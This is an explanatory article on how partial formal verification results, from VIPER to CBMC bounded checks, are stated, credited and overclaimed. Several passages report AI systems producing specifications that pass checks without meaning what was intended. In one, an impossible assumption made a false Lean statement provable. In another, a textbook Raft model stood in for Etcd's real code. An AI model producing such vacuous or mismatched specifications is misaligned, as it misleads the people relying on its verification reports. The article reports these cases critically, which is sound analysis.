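# How partial formal verification results are reported, credited and overclaimed

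## What a formal verification result says

Formal verification is the practice of proving, or checking exhaustively by machine, that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Engineers use it on processors, operating systems, cryptographic code and communication protocols. A formal result covers every input or every reachable state, within limits that the verifiers choose and, in careful papers, write down, whereas testing shows only how a program behaved on the inputs tried. Nearly all formal results are partial, covering only some of the system's properties, components, sizes or configurations. Buyers, managers and regulators often hear only that the system is "verified". An overclaim is a public statement that asserts or implies more than the formal result establishes.

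### The basic terms

A specification states precisely what a system must do. For a sorting function, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a function that discards its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification.

A model is a mathematical description used in place of the system, and which statements are true depends on the model chosen. For example, x + 1 is always greater than x if the model uses ordinary whole numbers, but not always if it uses 32-bit machine arithmetic, where adding one to the largest value wraps around to the smallest.

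A proof derives the property from the model by rules of logic. Proving that a doubling function returns an even number takes one step, since 2x is divisible by 2 for every integer x, and the conclusion covers infinitely many inputs that nobody has tested. Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so researchers have a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, check every step. Each proof also relies on assumptions that it does not establish, and a bad assumption can make the result meaningless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that sells verification, describes an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows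 from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

In model checking, software explores every state that a model can reach. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine possible combinations. The model checker starts with both lights red, follows every permitted change, and either finds a path to "both green" or establishes that there is none. Most programs have far too many states to list, so tools treat them symbolically. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes one such tool, Autoharness, which calls a function with inputs that stand for all possible values at once. Often the user must also set a bound on input size, loop iterations or number of objects, and the check is exhaustive only within that bound.

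A tool is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property can fail. Users normally have to take soundness on trust, so the tool is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the result to hold of the running system. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) lists what must be trusted for its proof about a network card driver to hold, including the theorem prover, an unverified linker, the translator that feeds the driver's code to the verification software, the processor, the operating system and the card itself. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a failure in one such part. Random inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime underneath it. The verification boundary separates code with machine-checked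 proofs from code that people trust without them.

### Six parts of a claim

A fully stated formal result has this form: tool or method T establishes that, under assumptions E, artefact A in version and configuration V has property P for all behaviours within bound B.

A function that reads a stream of data piece by piece shows what each part contributes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in its critique of OSS-Verify, a project by the AI company Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem. In that project, an AI agent proved that existing test programs for open-source libraries never crash. The example is a small library that lets a program open a stream, read up to a requested number of bytes, and close it. The read function remembers its position so that the next call carries on from there. Before copying, it trims requests that are too long, but it mistakenly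 trims them to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains.

On a first read the position is zero and the two lengths are equal. The library's test program opens a stream, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the stream. The proof that this program never crashes is correct. But if another program asks a 64-byte stream for 40 bytes and then for 40 more, the second call copies the remaining 24 bytes and then the 16 bytes that follow them in memory.

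The table compares this result with a much larger one. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved a theorem about xv6, a small operating system kernel that students use, and spelled out nearly every part of the claim. They write that they prove a precise theorem, not a vague statement that xv6 is correct or free of bugs.

| Part | Read function | xv6 kernel |
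|---|---|---|
| Artefact (A) | Executable containing the library and its one-read test program | Kernel binary and initial disk image |
| Version and configuration (V) | One particular build for RISC-V processors | Build from the project's "verified" branch, on eight cores |
| Property (P) | Normal termination, no memory errors, no failed assertions | Kernel's internal invariants hold; console shows only permitted output |
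| Bound (B) | Inputs smaller than 64 MB | Executions of any length; console output specified for certain commands only |
| Assumptions (E) | Models of the processor and of single-threaded Linux processes match reality | Models of the processor, shared memory and devices match reality |
| Tool (T) | Proof by an AI agent, checked in Rocq | Proof by AI agents under human direction, checked in Rocq |

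If the left-hand claim omits the artefact, it becomes "the read function never reads out of bounds", which is a false statement about the library instead of a true one about one test program. If it omits the version, it also covers code that nobody examined. When OSS-Verify's agent finds a genuine bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem about the patched binary, so the proof doesn't cover users who still run the unpatched release.

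Most people will take "verified" to mean "works" if the verified property isn't named. A read function that always returned zero bytes would satisfy the same theorem, because it would never crash. The xv6 theorem has a similar gap. It restricts what the console may print but doesn't require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out themselves, and add that anyone can run the system and see that it responds.

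Omitting the bound extends the claim to inputs of 64 MB and above. This matters in practice because some of the bugs that OSS-Verify uncovered appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes. Omitting the assumptions extends the claim to a program in which two threads read from the same stream, although the model of Linux has only one thread. Omitting the tool leaves the scope of the claim unchanged, but readers then cannot tell a Rocq proof from a week of random testing, or ask whether the tool is sound.

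### Kinds of partial result

"Partial" need not be a criticism. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) uses the word for limits of scope rather than defects. An organisation can know some parts of a system accurately and others not at all. Problems arise when someone treats the part as the whole, which can happen in several ways.

Some results cover only certain properties. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports a proof about the compression library inside xz-utils. As the title indicates, the proof is limited to memory safety and to decoder components. Memory safety means that the code never makes an invalid memory access. It doesn't guarantee that the decompressed file is correct, and it would not have prevented the best-known attack on xz-utils, in which the attacker used the project's release and build process.

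The same title names decoder components, so the result also covers only part of the library. Projects are often too large to verify in full. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign on a code base of about 34,000 functions. Volunteers and companies wrote contracts (small specifications for single functions), but according to the Rust Foundation, the number of hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction of the library covered. Other projects limit the proof by design. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) presents a transaction-signing application with verified logic, and lists the compiler, the virtual machine and the device's own software as trusted and unproved.

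News coverage often omits this kind of limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries. According to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude verified 123 libraries. However, Claude proved theorems about 239 test entry points, each of which typically exercises one fixed sequence of calls.

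A bounded result covers every case up to a limit, but no cases beyond it. The 64 MB bound above is generous; many tools stop after a few loop iterations.

A result can also concern a design rather than the code. Engineers write a model of a protocol by hand and prove it correct, and somebody else writes the program. If nobody shows that the program follows the model, the proof applies to the program only as far as the programmer followed the model. When AI systems write the models, they can also reproduce a published model instead of describing the real system. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark team that asked Claude to model how Etcd, a distributed database, implements the agreement algorithm Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, and this model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications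 scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the real code.

The last kind is a result that was true of an earlier version of the code. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, warn that changing one line of code can invalidate large amounts of formal reasoning. Rust ships a new standard library every six weeks, so the project described in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* runs its tools automatically as the code changes, though on a separate copy of the library. A project that doesn't recheck its proofs this way may have a proof about a version its users no longer run.

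The label "formally audited" appears in software marketing and could describe any of these results or none. In an audit, outside experts ordinarily review the code for a limited time and list the defects they find. "Formally audited" may mean that the auditors proved specific properties, that they ran an automated checker as part of the review, or simply that the audit was official. Only the first two involve formal verification, and even then a customer can't learn from the label which properties the auditors examined.

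The vagueness has commercial uses. Murray and van Oorschot observe that non-experts take words such as "proof" and "formally verified" to mean safety from all attacks, and that a manager may choose a verified product to avoid blame, whether or not they believe in the method. Certifiers may also give formal evidence certification credit, which means accepting it as meeting a required objective, sometimes in place of testing. *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (2025) found that users did not know what formal verification is and that some equated it with security.

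### Proofs about models, claims about the world

Even a formal result with all six parts is about a model, not the machine an attacker deals with. Murray, who had worked on such proofs himself, and van Oorschot base their account of proof on this difference. They describe a proof as a deductive statement about a formal model, which follows from axioms and logical rules. They call a claim that a real system is secure inductive, by which they mean empirical, since it rests on observation and new observations can overturn it.

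No observation can overturn a sound proof about a system, because the proof is about a model of that system. Formal models commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A row-hammer attack violates this assumption by accessing certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The attack can therefore break a verified system while the theorem about it remains true.

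Their other illustration is two lines of code that read an array element only after checking that the index is in range. One could model the processor's cache and prove that these lines affect only the parts of the cache that hold their own variables. In January 2018 researchers published the Spectre attack, which exploits modern processors' habit of executing instructions speculatively, before the range check has finished, and so affecting other parts of the cache too. The proof would still hold for the model, but the same claim about real processors had already been false for years.

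Much of the confusion lies in the word "secure", for which Murray and van Oorschot give three possible readings:

- the system withstands the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period;
- it withstands all possible attacks;
- it withstands all attacks feasible for an adversary with specified computing power and specified means of observation.

Many academics take a claim of security to mean security against a specified adversary. This reading fits a theorem, because no one can prove anything about an adversary that the model leaves out. The public tends to take the same claim to mean security against all possible attacks. For example, one proof established that programs on an ARM processor cannot leak information to each other. Its model contains registers and memory but no clock, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can measure time. Almost all large-scale proofs about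 information flow share that limit.

Murray and van Oorschot say that a proof concentrates doubt on its assumptions, a formulation they take from a 2017 paper by Herley and van Oorschot. An evaluator can set aside large parts of the code and ask whether the assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern settings that the operator controls, such as a feature that must stay switched off. Others concern the attacker's powers, which the defenders do not control, or the behaviour of hardware. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that many people outside certification laboratories have a reason to check any of them. Those who do check them usually use an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

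How much a proof is worth once an assumption fails probably depends on the assumption. If two threads share the stream in the earlier example, the theorem still applies to every single-threaded program. But if the proof checker is unsound, the proof may be invalid, and the theorem may not hold even for those programs.

### The opposite error

Even with all these qualifications, a proof is more than another test report. Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs, also gives conditional assurance. According to Murray and van Oorschot, that assurance depends on the deployed program never reaching a state the fuzzer did not visit, and they judge the chance of that to be vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. The assumptions behind a good proof, by contrast, may well hold.

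Gerwin Klein, who worked on the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". He added that this was not an absolute guarantee but was "definitely a big deal". In 2026, Tolmach and Klaus encountered a more dismissive view in replies to an engineer who had used AI and formal methods to find bugs. Some readers said that nobody knows what such proofs verify. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the answer, but they reasonably argue that the complaint applies to proofs about models and specifications that no one reviewed, and not to seL4, where experts spent years on the specification.

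Even the narrow theorem about the read function is stronger than the criticism suggests. It covers every input below 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

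## The VIPER microprocessor, sold as proven correct

In the early 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory in Malvern, encountered the limits of hardware testing. Aircraft, cars and medical equipment were starting to use ordinary microprocessors, although manufacturers did not specify these chips precisely and revisions sold under the same part number sometimes behaved differently. John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott therefore designed VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), a 32-bit processor simple enough to reason about. It had few registers and no interrupts, and it halted on an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory timeout.

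Cullyer and Pygott wrote in 1987 that they had used formal methods "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie notes that the same paper made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. The marketing left this out. A 1988 advertisement described VIPER as the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". The licensees were not alone in using this wording, which also appeared on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE that September. Journalists went further. *The Engineer* reported in 1988 that the chip had been mathematically proved free of design faults. *New Scientist* had called it "the mathematically perfect chip" in October 1986, three months before anyone published a machine-checked proof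 of any part of it.

### Four levels and the links between them

RSRE described VIPER at four levels of detail and planned to prove that each lower description correctly implemented the one above it. The top level gives the effect of one instruction on everything a programmer can see. The second, the major-state machine, splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The third, the block model, describes the main subsystems, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and how they connect. The fourth, the gate level, describes the circuit that the manufacturers built.

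RSRE hired Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, to do the upper-level proofs with the HOL proof assistant. NASA later paid for an outside review, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which examined every link.

| Link | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major-state machine | Cullyer's hand proof, then Cohn's machine proof | Hand proof invalid; machine proof complete |
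| Major-state machine to block model | None | Cohn abandoned this route |
| Top level directly to block model | Cohn's analysis in HOL | Unfinished |
| Block model in logic to block model in a simulation language | Translation by hand | Informal |
| Block model to gates | Simulation | Nobody showed that it covered every case |

Cullyer's hand proof of the first link took three weeks. The machine proof took six months and more than a million inference steps, and during it Cohn discovered an error in the major-state description that Cullyer's proof had missed. The description checked for illegal instructions by looking at the previous contents of the instruction register instead of the instruction just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and completed the proof. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor: The First Level* (Cohn, 1987) reports the result and, as its subtitle indicates,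 covers only the first link. The proof does not cover how the processor adds or compares numbers, because both descriptions use the same unexamined expression for the ALU.

The block model does deal with arithmetic, but RSRE had specified it partly in logic and partly as a drawing. Cohn had to combine the two, and guessed some of the connections by matching line names. In the first attempt, Cohn swapped two lines. HOL still derived plausible results from the faulty description, until Cohn happened to notice the mistake. With the corrected version, Cohn worked out what the block model does for each type of instruction and proved that no type was missing.

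The remaining task was to show that these results agreed with the top level. For addition, the top level takes the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum, whereas the block model takes the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. Most engineers would accept that the two are the same, but HOL had no theory of bit strings to prove it with, and other cases were much less obvious. The work stopped after some seven million inferences, with limited money and little research interest in what was left. *Correctness properties of the Viper block model* (Cohn, 1988) described the proof as partially completed. The design team read through the results and saw no obvious errors.

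To check the levels below the block model, the designers used a second version of the model, written in ELLA, a language for simulating hardware. No formal theory connected ELLA to the logic that Cohn used. The designers compared the ELLA version with the manufacturers' circuits by a method they called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so one test with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two. A set of such tests that covers every possible combination of inputs is as good as testing each combination separately.

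Brock and Hunt found two gaps in how RSRE applied this method. RSRE used more than 6,000 test patterns but never proved that together they covered every case. The method also does little to reduce the number of patterns needed for arithmetic, where most input bits affect the result. Checking the carry output of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2^(n+2) patterns, which is about 64 for 4 bits and 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore split the ALU into eight 4-bit slices, checked the slices, and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them.

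The only complete machine proof was therefore about the major-state machine, which has no formal link to anything below it. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been thoroughly simulated and informally checked, as good engineers would do, but not formally verified. They had some stake in the outcome, because their employer, Computational Logic of Austin, Texas, had its own verified processor, the FM8502, and they compared VIPER with it throughout. But Cohn, whose work RSRE had funded, had already reached much the same view, and Cullyer, who had by then left RSRE, wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft of the review.

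### What the top-level specification left out

Even a complete chain of proofs down to the gates would have established less than the buyer of a safety-critical chip might expect, because the top-level specification includes no clock and no external signals. The specification is a function called NEXT, which takes the contents of memory, the program counter, three registers and two flags, and returns their new values after one instruction.

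NEXT therefore cannot describe a memory that takes too long to respond, or an operator who resets the machine. VIPER halted on a memory timeout as a safety feature, but the circuit for this could have been faulty without violating the specification. RSRE knew about the omission. Modelling timeouts would have required a notion of time and an unpredictable input, and when the designers started, they weren't confident that they could extend their method that far. The FM8502's specification solved the problem with an extra parameter that represents arbitrary memory delays.

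Addition had a less obvious gap. NEXT specifies which bits come out, but RSRE never proved that the operation corresponds to either signed or unsigned addition, and never formally defined what the overflow signal means. In the usual signed notation, a word of 32 ones means −1, but as an unsigned number it means 4,294,967,295. If VIPER adds 1 to it, the result is 32 zeros, which is the correct sum for −1 and the wrong one for 4,294,967,295. Because the specification doesn't relate the bits to numbers, a programmer could not use it to prove that a routine computes a + b whenever no overflow occurs. Brock and Hunt added that this didn't make the specification wrong.

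The advertisements therefore left out three parts of a properly stated claim: the level of description at which the proof stopped, the behaviour outside the specification, and the assumptions, such as that nobody resets the machine in the middle of an instruction. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn asked for all three whenever someone calls a system verified. Cohn noted that assumptions appear as explicit conditions in a theorem but tend to disappear from informal summaries. Cohn also warned that promotional claims like VIPER's "could have catastrophic results" if people took them as assurances that the design could not fail.

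### Customers, a lawsuit and Parliament

By the time these criticisms circulated, several companies had invested in VIPER. Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had obtained a licence in January 1988 to exploit the work commercially. Cohn's second report reached RSRE that May, but Charter later claimed that it did not see the findings until mid-1989.

The first commercial user was Teknis International Railroad Systems, of Adelaide, which was building a A$12 million signalling and level-crossing system for Australia's national railway. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening to sue the ministry and Charter for alleged misrepresentation. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, forwarded the article to a mailing list of HOL users. Teknis had been working with the chip for 18 months when it learned of the critical reports, and it wanted assurances that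 VIPER could meet the claims made for it. Marconi, which was making prototype chips, had asked the ministry what anyone could guarantee about VIPER. According to Marconi, the ministry cancelled their meeting. Marconi scaled back its commitment while it waited for an answer. The ministry told *Computer Weekly* that the issue was how to interpret the words used to describe VIPER's dependability, and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe.

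Teknis does not seem to have sued, since in 1996 MacKenzie still described Charter's lawsuit as unique. Charter first asked informally for compensation, then complained to members of Parliament and the press. In January 1991 it sued the Secretary of State for Defence in the High Court, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case vigorously.

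It is hard to tell how much of Charter's loss came from the claim that VIPER was proven correct. VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred familiar processors, even with their known bugs. Government policy also prevented the ministry from requiring VIPER in its own projects. Only one defence project and the Australian crossings had adopted it when Charter sued.

While the case was pending, the MP Tam Dalyell asked the ministry a series of questions. Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament, gives the reply of 23 May by Kenneth Carlisle, a defence minister. Carlisle acknowledged that theoreticians disagreed over whether VIPER was "proved" in a formal mathematical sense, but said its designers had verified it by the best methods available and nobody had found an error in the design. The ministry still considered it the best microprocessor design on offer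 for safety-critical work, civil or military, but none of the safety-critical systems under the ministry's own control used it. Dalyell also asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility if a design error caused injury or death in such a system. Carlisle answered only that it would deal with any such question in the light of the relevant law.

Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no court ever ruled on what "proof" means. By 5 June an email was circulating under the title "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn". Dalyell asked again on 20 June about the chip's market launch and the ministry's dealings with Charter, and Hansard records that Carlisle had nothing to add. A few days later Dalyell asked what representations the ministry had received from Charter's liquidators, and Hansard gives the answer as "None".

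### Was it a dispute about the meaning of proof?

The theoreticians' debate that Carlisle mentioned was older than the chip. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, and in time they find most of the mistakes. Even so, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before anyone spotted a fatal flaw. Formal verifications of programs are so long and tedious that nobody reads them, so De Millo and colleagues thought people could accept them only on faith or not at all. Cohn's verification, with its millions of inferences, seems to be a good example.

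Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, replied to the article in a *Letter to the Editor* that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, regardless of any vote. He thought the article made some excellent observations but contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with only its most naive supporters.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that logic alone cannot establish what a physical machine will do. Murray and van Oorschot later made the same point about security.

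In a foreword to Brock and Hunt's review, Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, cited Fetzer and conceded that, strictly speaking, no one can claim to have proved a physical device correct. The team was nevertheless confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests. It had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the correctness of the design, with parity bits, built-in tests and a later version in which two processors check each other and stop if they disagree. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design, in case the design software or the manufacturing process introduced faults. RSRE had replaced intelligent exhaustion, which Kershaw thought relied too heavily on human diligence, with an automatic tool called NODEN. In August 1989 NODEN confirmed the lower levels of the newer VIPER 1A, apart from some comparators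 with too many inputs for it to handle.

Most of this is a sensible account of how to build a reliable chip, and the NODEN result closed part of the gap. But Fetzer's point applies to every chip, while Brock and Hunt's criticism was specific to VIPER. They had asked whether anyone had proved that its gate-level description implements its top-level one. Such a proof was possible because both are descriptions, but most of it did not exist.

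The absence of known design errors counts in the chip's favour, but it isn't evidence of a proof, and the chip had so few users that errors had little chance to surface. The mistakes that Cohn found in the specifications never appeared in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers were working from different documents. This suggests that a proof about the specifications would have revealed little about the chips themselves.

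Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, offered a stronger defence after the lawsuit collapsed. He argued that if only formal derivations count as proofs, most of mathematics is unproven. This is true, but VIPER's lower links probably don't meet the looser standard of ordinary mathematics either. An ordinary proof by cases has to show that the cases cover everything, and RSRE had not shown this for its 6,000 patterns. The wider community also could not scrutinise the work in the way De Millo and colleagues described, because RSRE had not documented the individual analyses and the manufacturers kept the gate-level designs confidential.

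In April 1991, a month before Carlisle's answer, the ministry itself had issued an interim standard for safety-critical software. The standard distinguished a formal proof, in which every formula is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas, from a rigorous argument of the kind found in scientific journals. Its guidance added that a rigorous argument is no substitute for a formal proof.

*The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) took the controversy as a sign of fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. That describes the wider debate well but explains less about VIPER. MacKenzie knew of only one published reply from a member of the team, and it did not challenge the formal definition of proof. The missing steps could also be supplied by further work. MacKenzie's notes list several later attempts to do this, including a 1991 report by Pygott on verifying the ALU and a 1993 paper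 by Wai Wong of Cambridge, *Formal verification of VIPER's ALU*.

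## Bounded checks and the message "verification successful"

RSRE never showed that its 6,000 test patterns for VIPER covered every case. A bounded model checker automatically covers every case up to a limit on execution length. It can also check whether longer executions exist. With this second check on, a clean result means that no execution exceeds the limit, so the checker has covered them all. The tool can display the same success message whether the second check is on or off.

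In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) describe CBMC, a C program checker they help to develop. Thousands of programmers have used it on software including the Linux kernel.

### From a loop to a formula

CBMC starts by unrolling the program's loops. For a bound of k, it replaces each loop with k copies of its body, each nested inside the one before and guarded by the loop's condition. For k = 5, the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* shows five nested "if" statements and no loop. CBMC then translates this loop-free program into a logical formula E, whose solutions correspond to the program's possible executions, and combines it with the negation of the required property P. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the combined formula as E ∧ ¬P. A solver then searches for values that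 make this formula true. Any such values describe an execution that violates P, and CBMC can print that execution step by step. If the solver establishes that none exist, no execution within the bound violates P.

Kroening and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that asks for the user's name. Its loop stores one character per iteration in a 16-byte buffer until the user presses Enter, however long the name is. A password, "secret!", is stored next to the buffer in memory. If the user types 16 characters, the buffer has no room for the zero byte that marks the end of a string, so the program prints the password after the name. A 17th character overflows the buffer.

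In the unrolled program, the nth copy of the loop body stores character cₙ at position n − 1, and the valid positions are 0 to 15. An overflow in that copy requires

c₁ ≠ Enter ∧ … ∧ cₙ ≠ Enter ∧ n − 1 ≥ 16.

At bound 10, n is at most 10, so nothing satisfies the last condition, and CBMC reports success if the user has asked only for array checks. At bound 20, the solver can choose n = 17 and any 17 characters other than Enter. Kroening and colleagues ran the program at this bound, and CBMC reported the overflow.

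"No violation at bound k" therefore means that the checked properties hold, under the stated assumptions, in every execution that stays within k iterations of each loop. CBMC discards all other executions, including everything the program does after a loop that runs more than k times. The CProver manual gives the extreme example of a loop of 10,000 iterations followed by an assertion that always fails. With a small bound, no execution reaches the assertion, so CBMC doesn't report the failure.

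### Checking the bound itself

An unwinding assertion is a check that CBMC inserts after the last copy of a loop body. It requires the loop's condition to be false at that point. If this holds for every input, no execution needs more iterations than the bound allows. Otherwise, CBMC reports a failure and can print an execution that exceeds the bound.

The table shows the verdicts for the name program and for a corrected version that stops reading after 15 characters.

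| Program | Bound | Without unwinding assertions | With unwinding assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | Successful; overflow missed | Failed: loop can continue past the bound |
| Original | 20 | Failed: overflow | Failed: overflow |
| Corrected | 10 | Successful, within the bound | Failed: loop can continue past the bound |
| Corrected | 20 | Successful, within the bound | Successful for every input |

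At bound 10, the faulty program and the corrected one both pass without unwinding assertions and both fail with them. The failure means that the check was incomplete, not that the program has a bug. No bound is large enough for the faulty program, because a user can keep typing indefinitely. The corrected program never runs more than 15 iterations, so at bound 20 it can be reported as simply "verified" rather than "verified up to 20 iterations".

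Even that result covers only one property. A version that accepted 16 characters would also pass the array check, because all 16 fit in the buffer, but would still print the password.

*Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) words the distinction carefully for ESBMC, a similar tool. If the unwinding assertions pass, the guarantee is unconditional for that program. Otherwise, it is explicitly limited to depth b, the bound.

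Some loops have a limit small enough to reach. Kroening and colleagues check a binary search, which halves the range at each step. For 16 elements, a bound of 6 is sufficient, and the unwinding assertion fails at any lower bound. Other loops have a limit, but it is impractical to check up to it. *Kani* (2026), a paper about a checker for Rust that is built on CBMC, gives the example of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. On 64-bit numbers the algorithm needs at most 93 iterations, so a bound of 94 would be complete. (The bound is one higher because the program tests the loop's condition once more than it runs the body.) But the resulting formula is too large for solvers in practice. Kani's users can instead write a loop contract, which states something that every iteration preserves. The tool then checks one arbitrary iteration, and the result doesn't depend on a bound.

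A failed unwinding assertion can also reveal a real bug. *CBMC as debugging*, a tutorial, simplifies a case from a memory allocator that doubled a block's size until it was at least as large as the size requested. At a bound of 4, without unwinding assertions, CBMC examined only four iterations of the loop and printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". With unwinding assertions, it reported failure at bounds of 4, 40 and 80. The execution it printed showed why no bound was enough. After enough doublings the size overflowed to zero, where it stayed, so the loop never ended.

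### What CBMC does by default

For years, CBMC users had to enable unwinding assertions themselves, and the tutorial tells readers to always add the option. According to CBMC's *CHANGELOG*, version 6.0.0 enabled a set of checks by default and added an option to turn unwinding assertions off. Debian's manual page, *CBMC(1)*, lists unwinding assertions among these defaults, along with checks for array bounds, invalid pointers, division by zero and signed overflow. The CProver manual still describes unwinding assertions as optional.

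The same command can therefore produce opposite verdicts in different versions. If an engineer sets a bound of 10 and requests an array check on the name program, version 5 reports success and version 6 reports failure. Readers need the version number and the full command to interpret an old log that ends in "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL".

Under the older defaults, CBMC could even report success without checking anything. Kroening and colleagues ran version 5.12 on a function that returns the absolute value of an integer. Nobody had specified a property, so CBMC generated zero verification conditions. It reported that number on one line and printed "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" on the next. When they switched on the overflow check, the function failed for −2,147,483,648, because its absolute value exceeds the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2,147,483,647. Version 6 makes that check by default, but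 no default can protect against a user's assumption that no input satisfies. Every check after such an assumption passes, for the same reason that the false statement about 3^x = 5 became provable in Lean.

### How tools word a clean result

The manual page states that an assertion cannot fail "within a given number of loop iterations", but the success message omits this limit. CBMC prints a warning for certain options that make its analysis unsound. According to the CProver manual, these include setting a bound without unwinding assertions and letting CBMC abandon paths that grow too complex. The warning is separate from the verdict, so a dashboard that displays only the final line will not show it.

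Alloy, a language developed at MIT for modelling software designs, has a more cautious message. Its analyser searches for a counterexample among all cases up to a given size and, if it finds none, reports that the assertion "may be valid". This is accurate because, as *A Dual-Engine for Early Analysis of Critical Systems* (2014) explains, the lack of a counterexample implies only that none exists within the sizes examined, which is not a proof. But the analyser prints the same words after a trivial search as after an extensive one, so the reader still needs to know the sizes.

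To save memory, TLC, the model checker for Lamport's specification language TLA+, stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already visited and may never explore what follows from it. When it finishes without finding an error, it therefore prints an estimate of the probability that it missed reachable states in this way. The estimate is usually tiny, and a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the design is wrong. It doesn't cover the user's choice of model size, so if an engineer checks a protocol with three servers, the estimate has no bearing on a system with five.

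CBMC's message is the easiest of the three to overclaim from because only it sounds final. Alloy's wording can understate a result, since the sizes examined are sometimes provably sufficient to establish the property for all sizes.

### The small scope hypothesis

Bounds limit different things in different kinds of verification. Tools for smart contracts often limit loop iterations, much as CBMC does, whereas certificates for neural networks limit how far an input may change. In Alloy the main bound is the scope, the maximum number of objects of each type, such as users, files or rooms. A second bound limits the number of time steps.

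*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) gives the defaults as a scope of 3 and 10 steps, and its experiments show why users rarely go much higher. At the default settings, every design in its benchmark took less than a minute to check on a laptop. Raising the scope by one multiplied the time by a large factor, at least ten for some versions of a course management system. Adding steps usually increased the time much less.

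The usual justification for such small scopes is the small scope hypothesis, which Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, quotes as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". Many design errors do need only a few objects. For example, two transactions are enough for a deadlock if each holds a resource the other needs.

The hypothesis generalises from past bugs and covers only "most" bugs, so a bounded check can still miss one. *Alloy meets TLA+* (2016) describes a hotel model in which guests should be able to enter only their own rooms. The model has a flaw, but a check with fewer than five points in time misses it, which the paper says gives the user a "false sense of safety".

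*Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016) studies Chord, a protocol for locating data in a peer-to-peer network. It reports that increasing the number of nodes from 5 to 6 in a draft model produced many new counterexamples, but going from 6 to 7 or more never produced another. This supports the small scope hypothesis, since six is a small number, but anyone who had stopped at five would have passed a faulty design, and no one could have known in advance that six was enough. The final Alloy check covered up to nine nodes.

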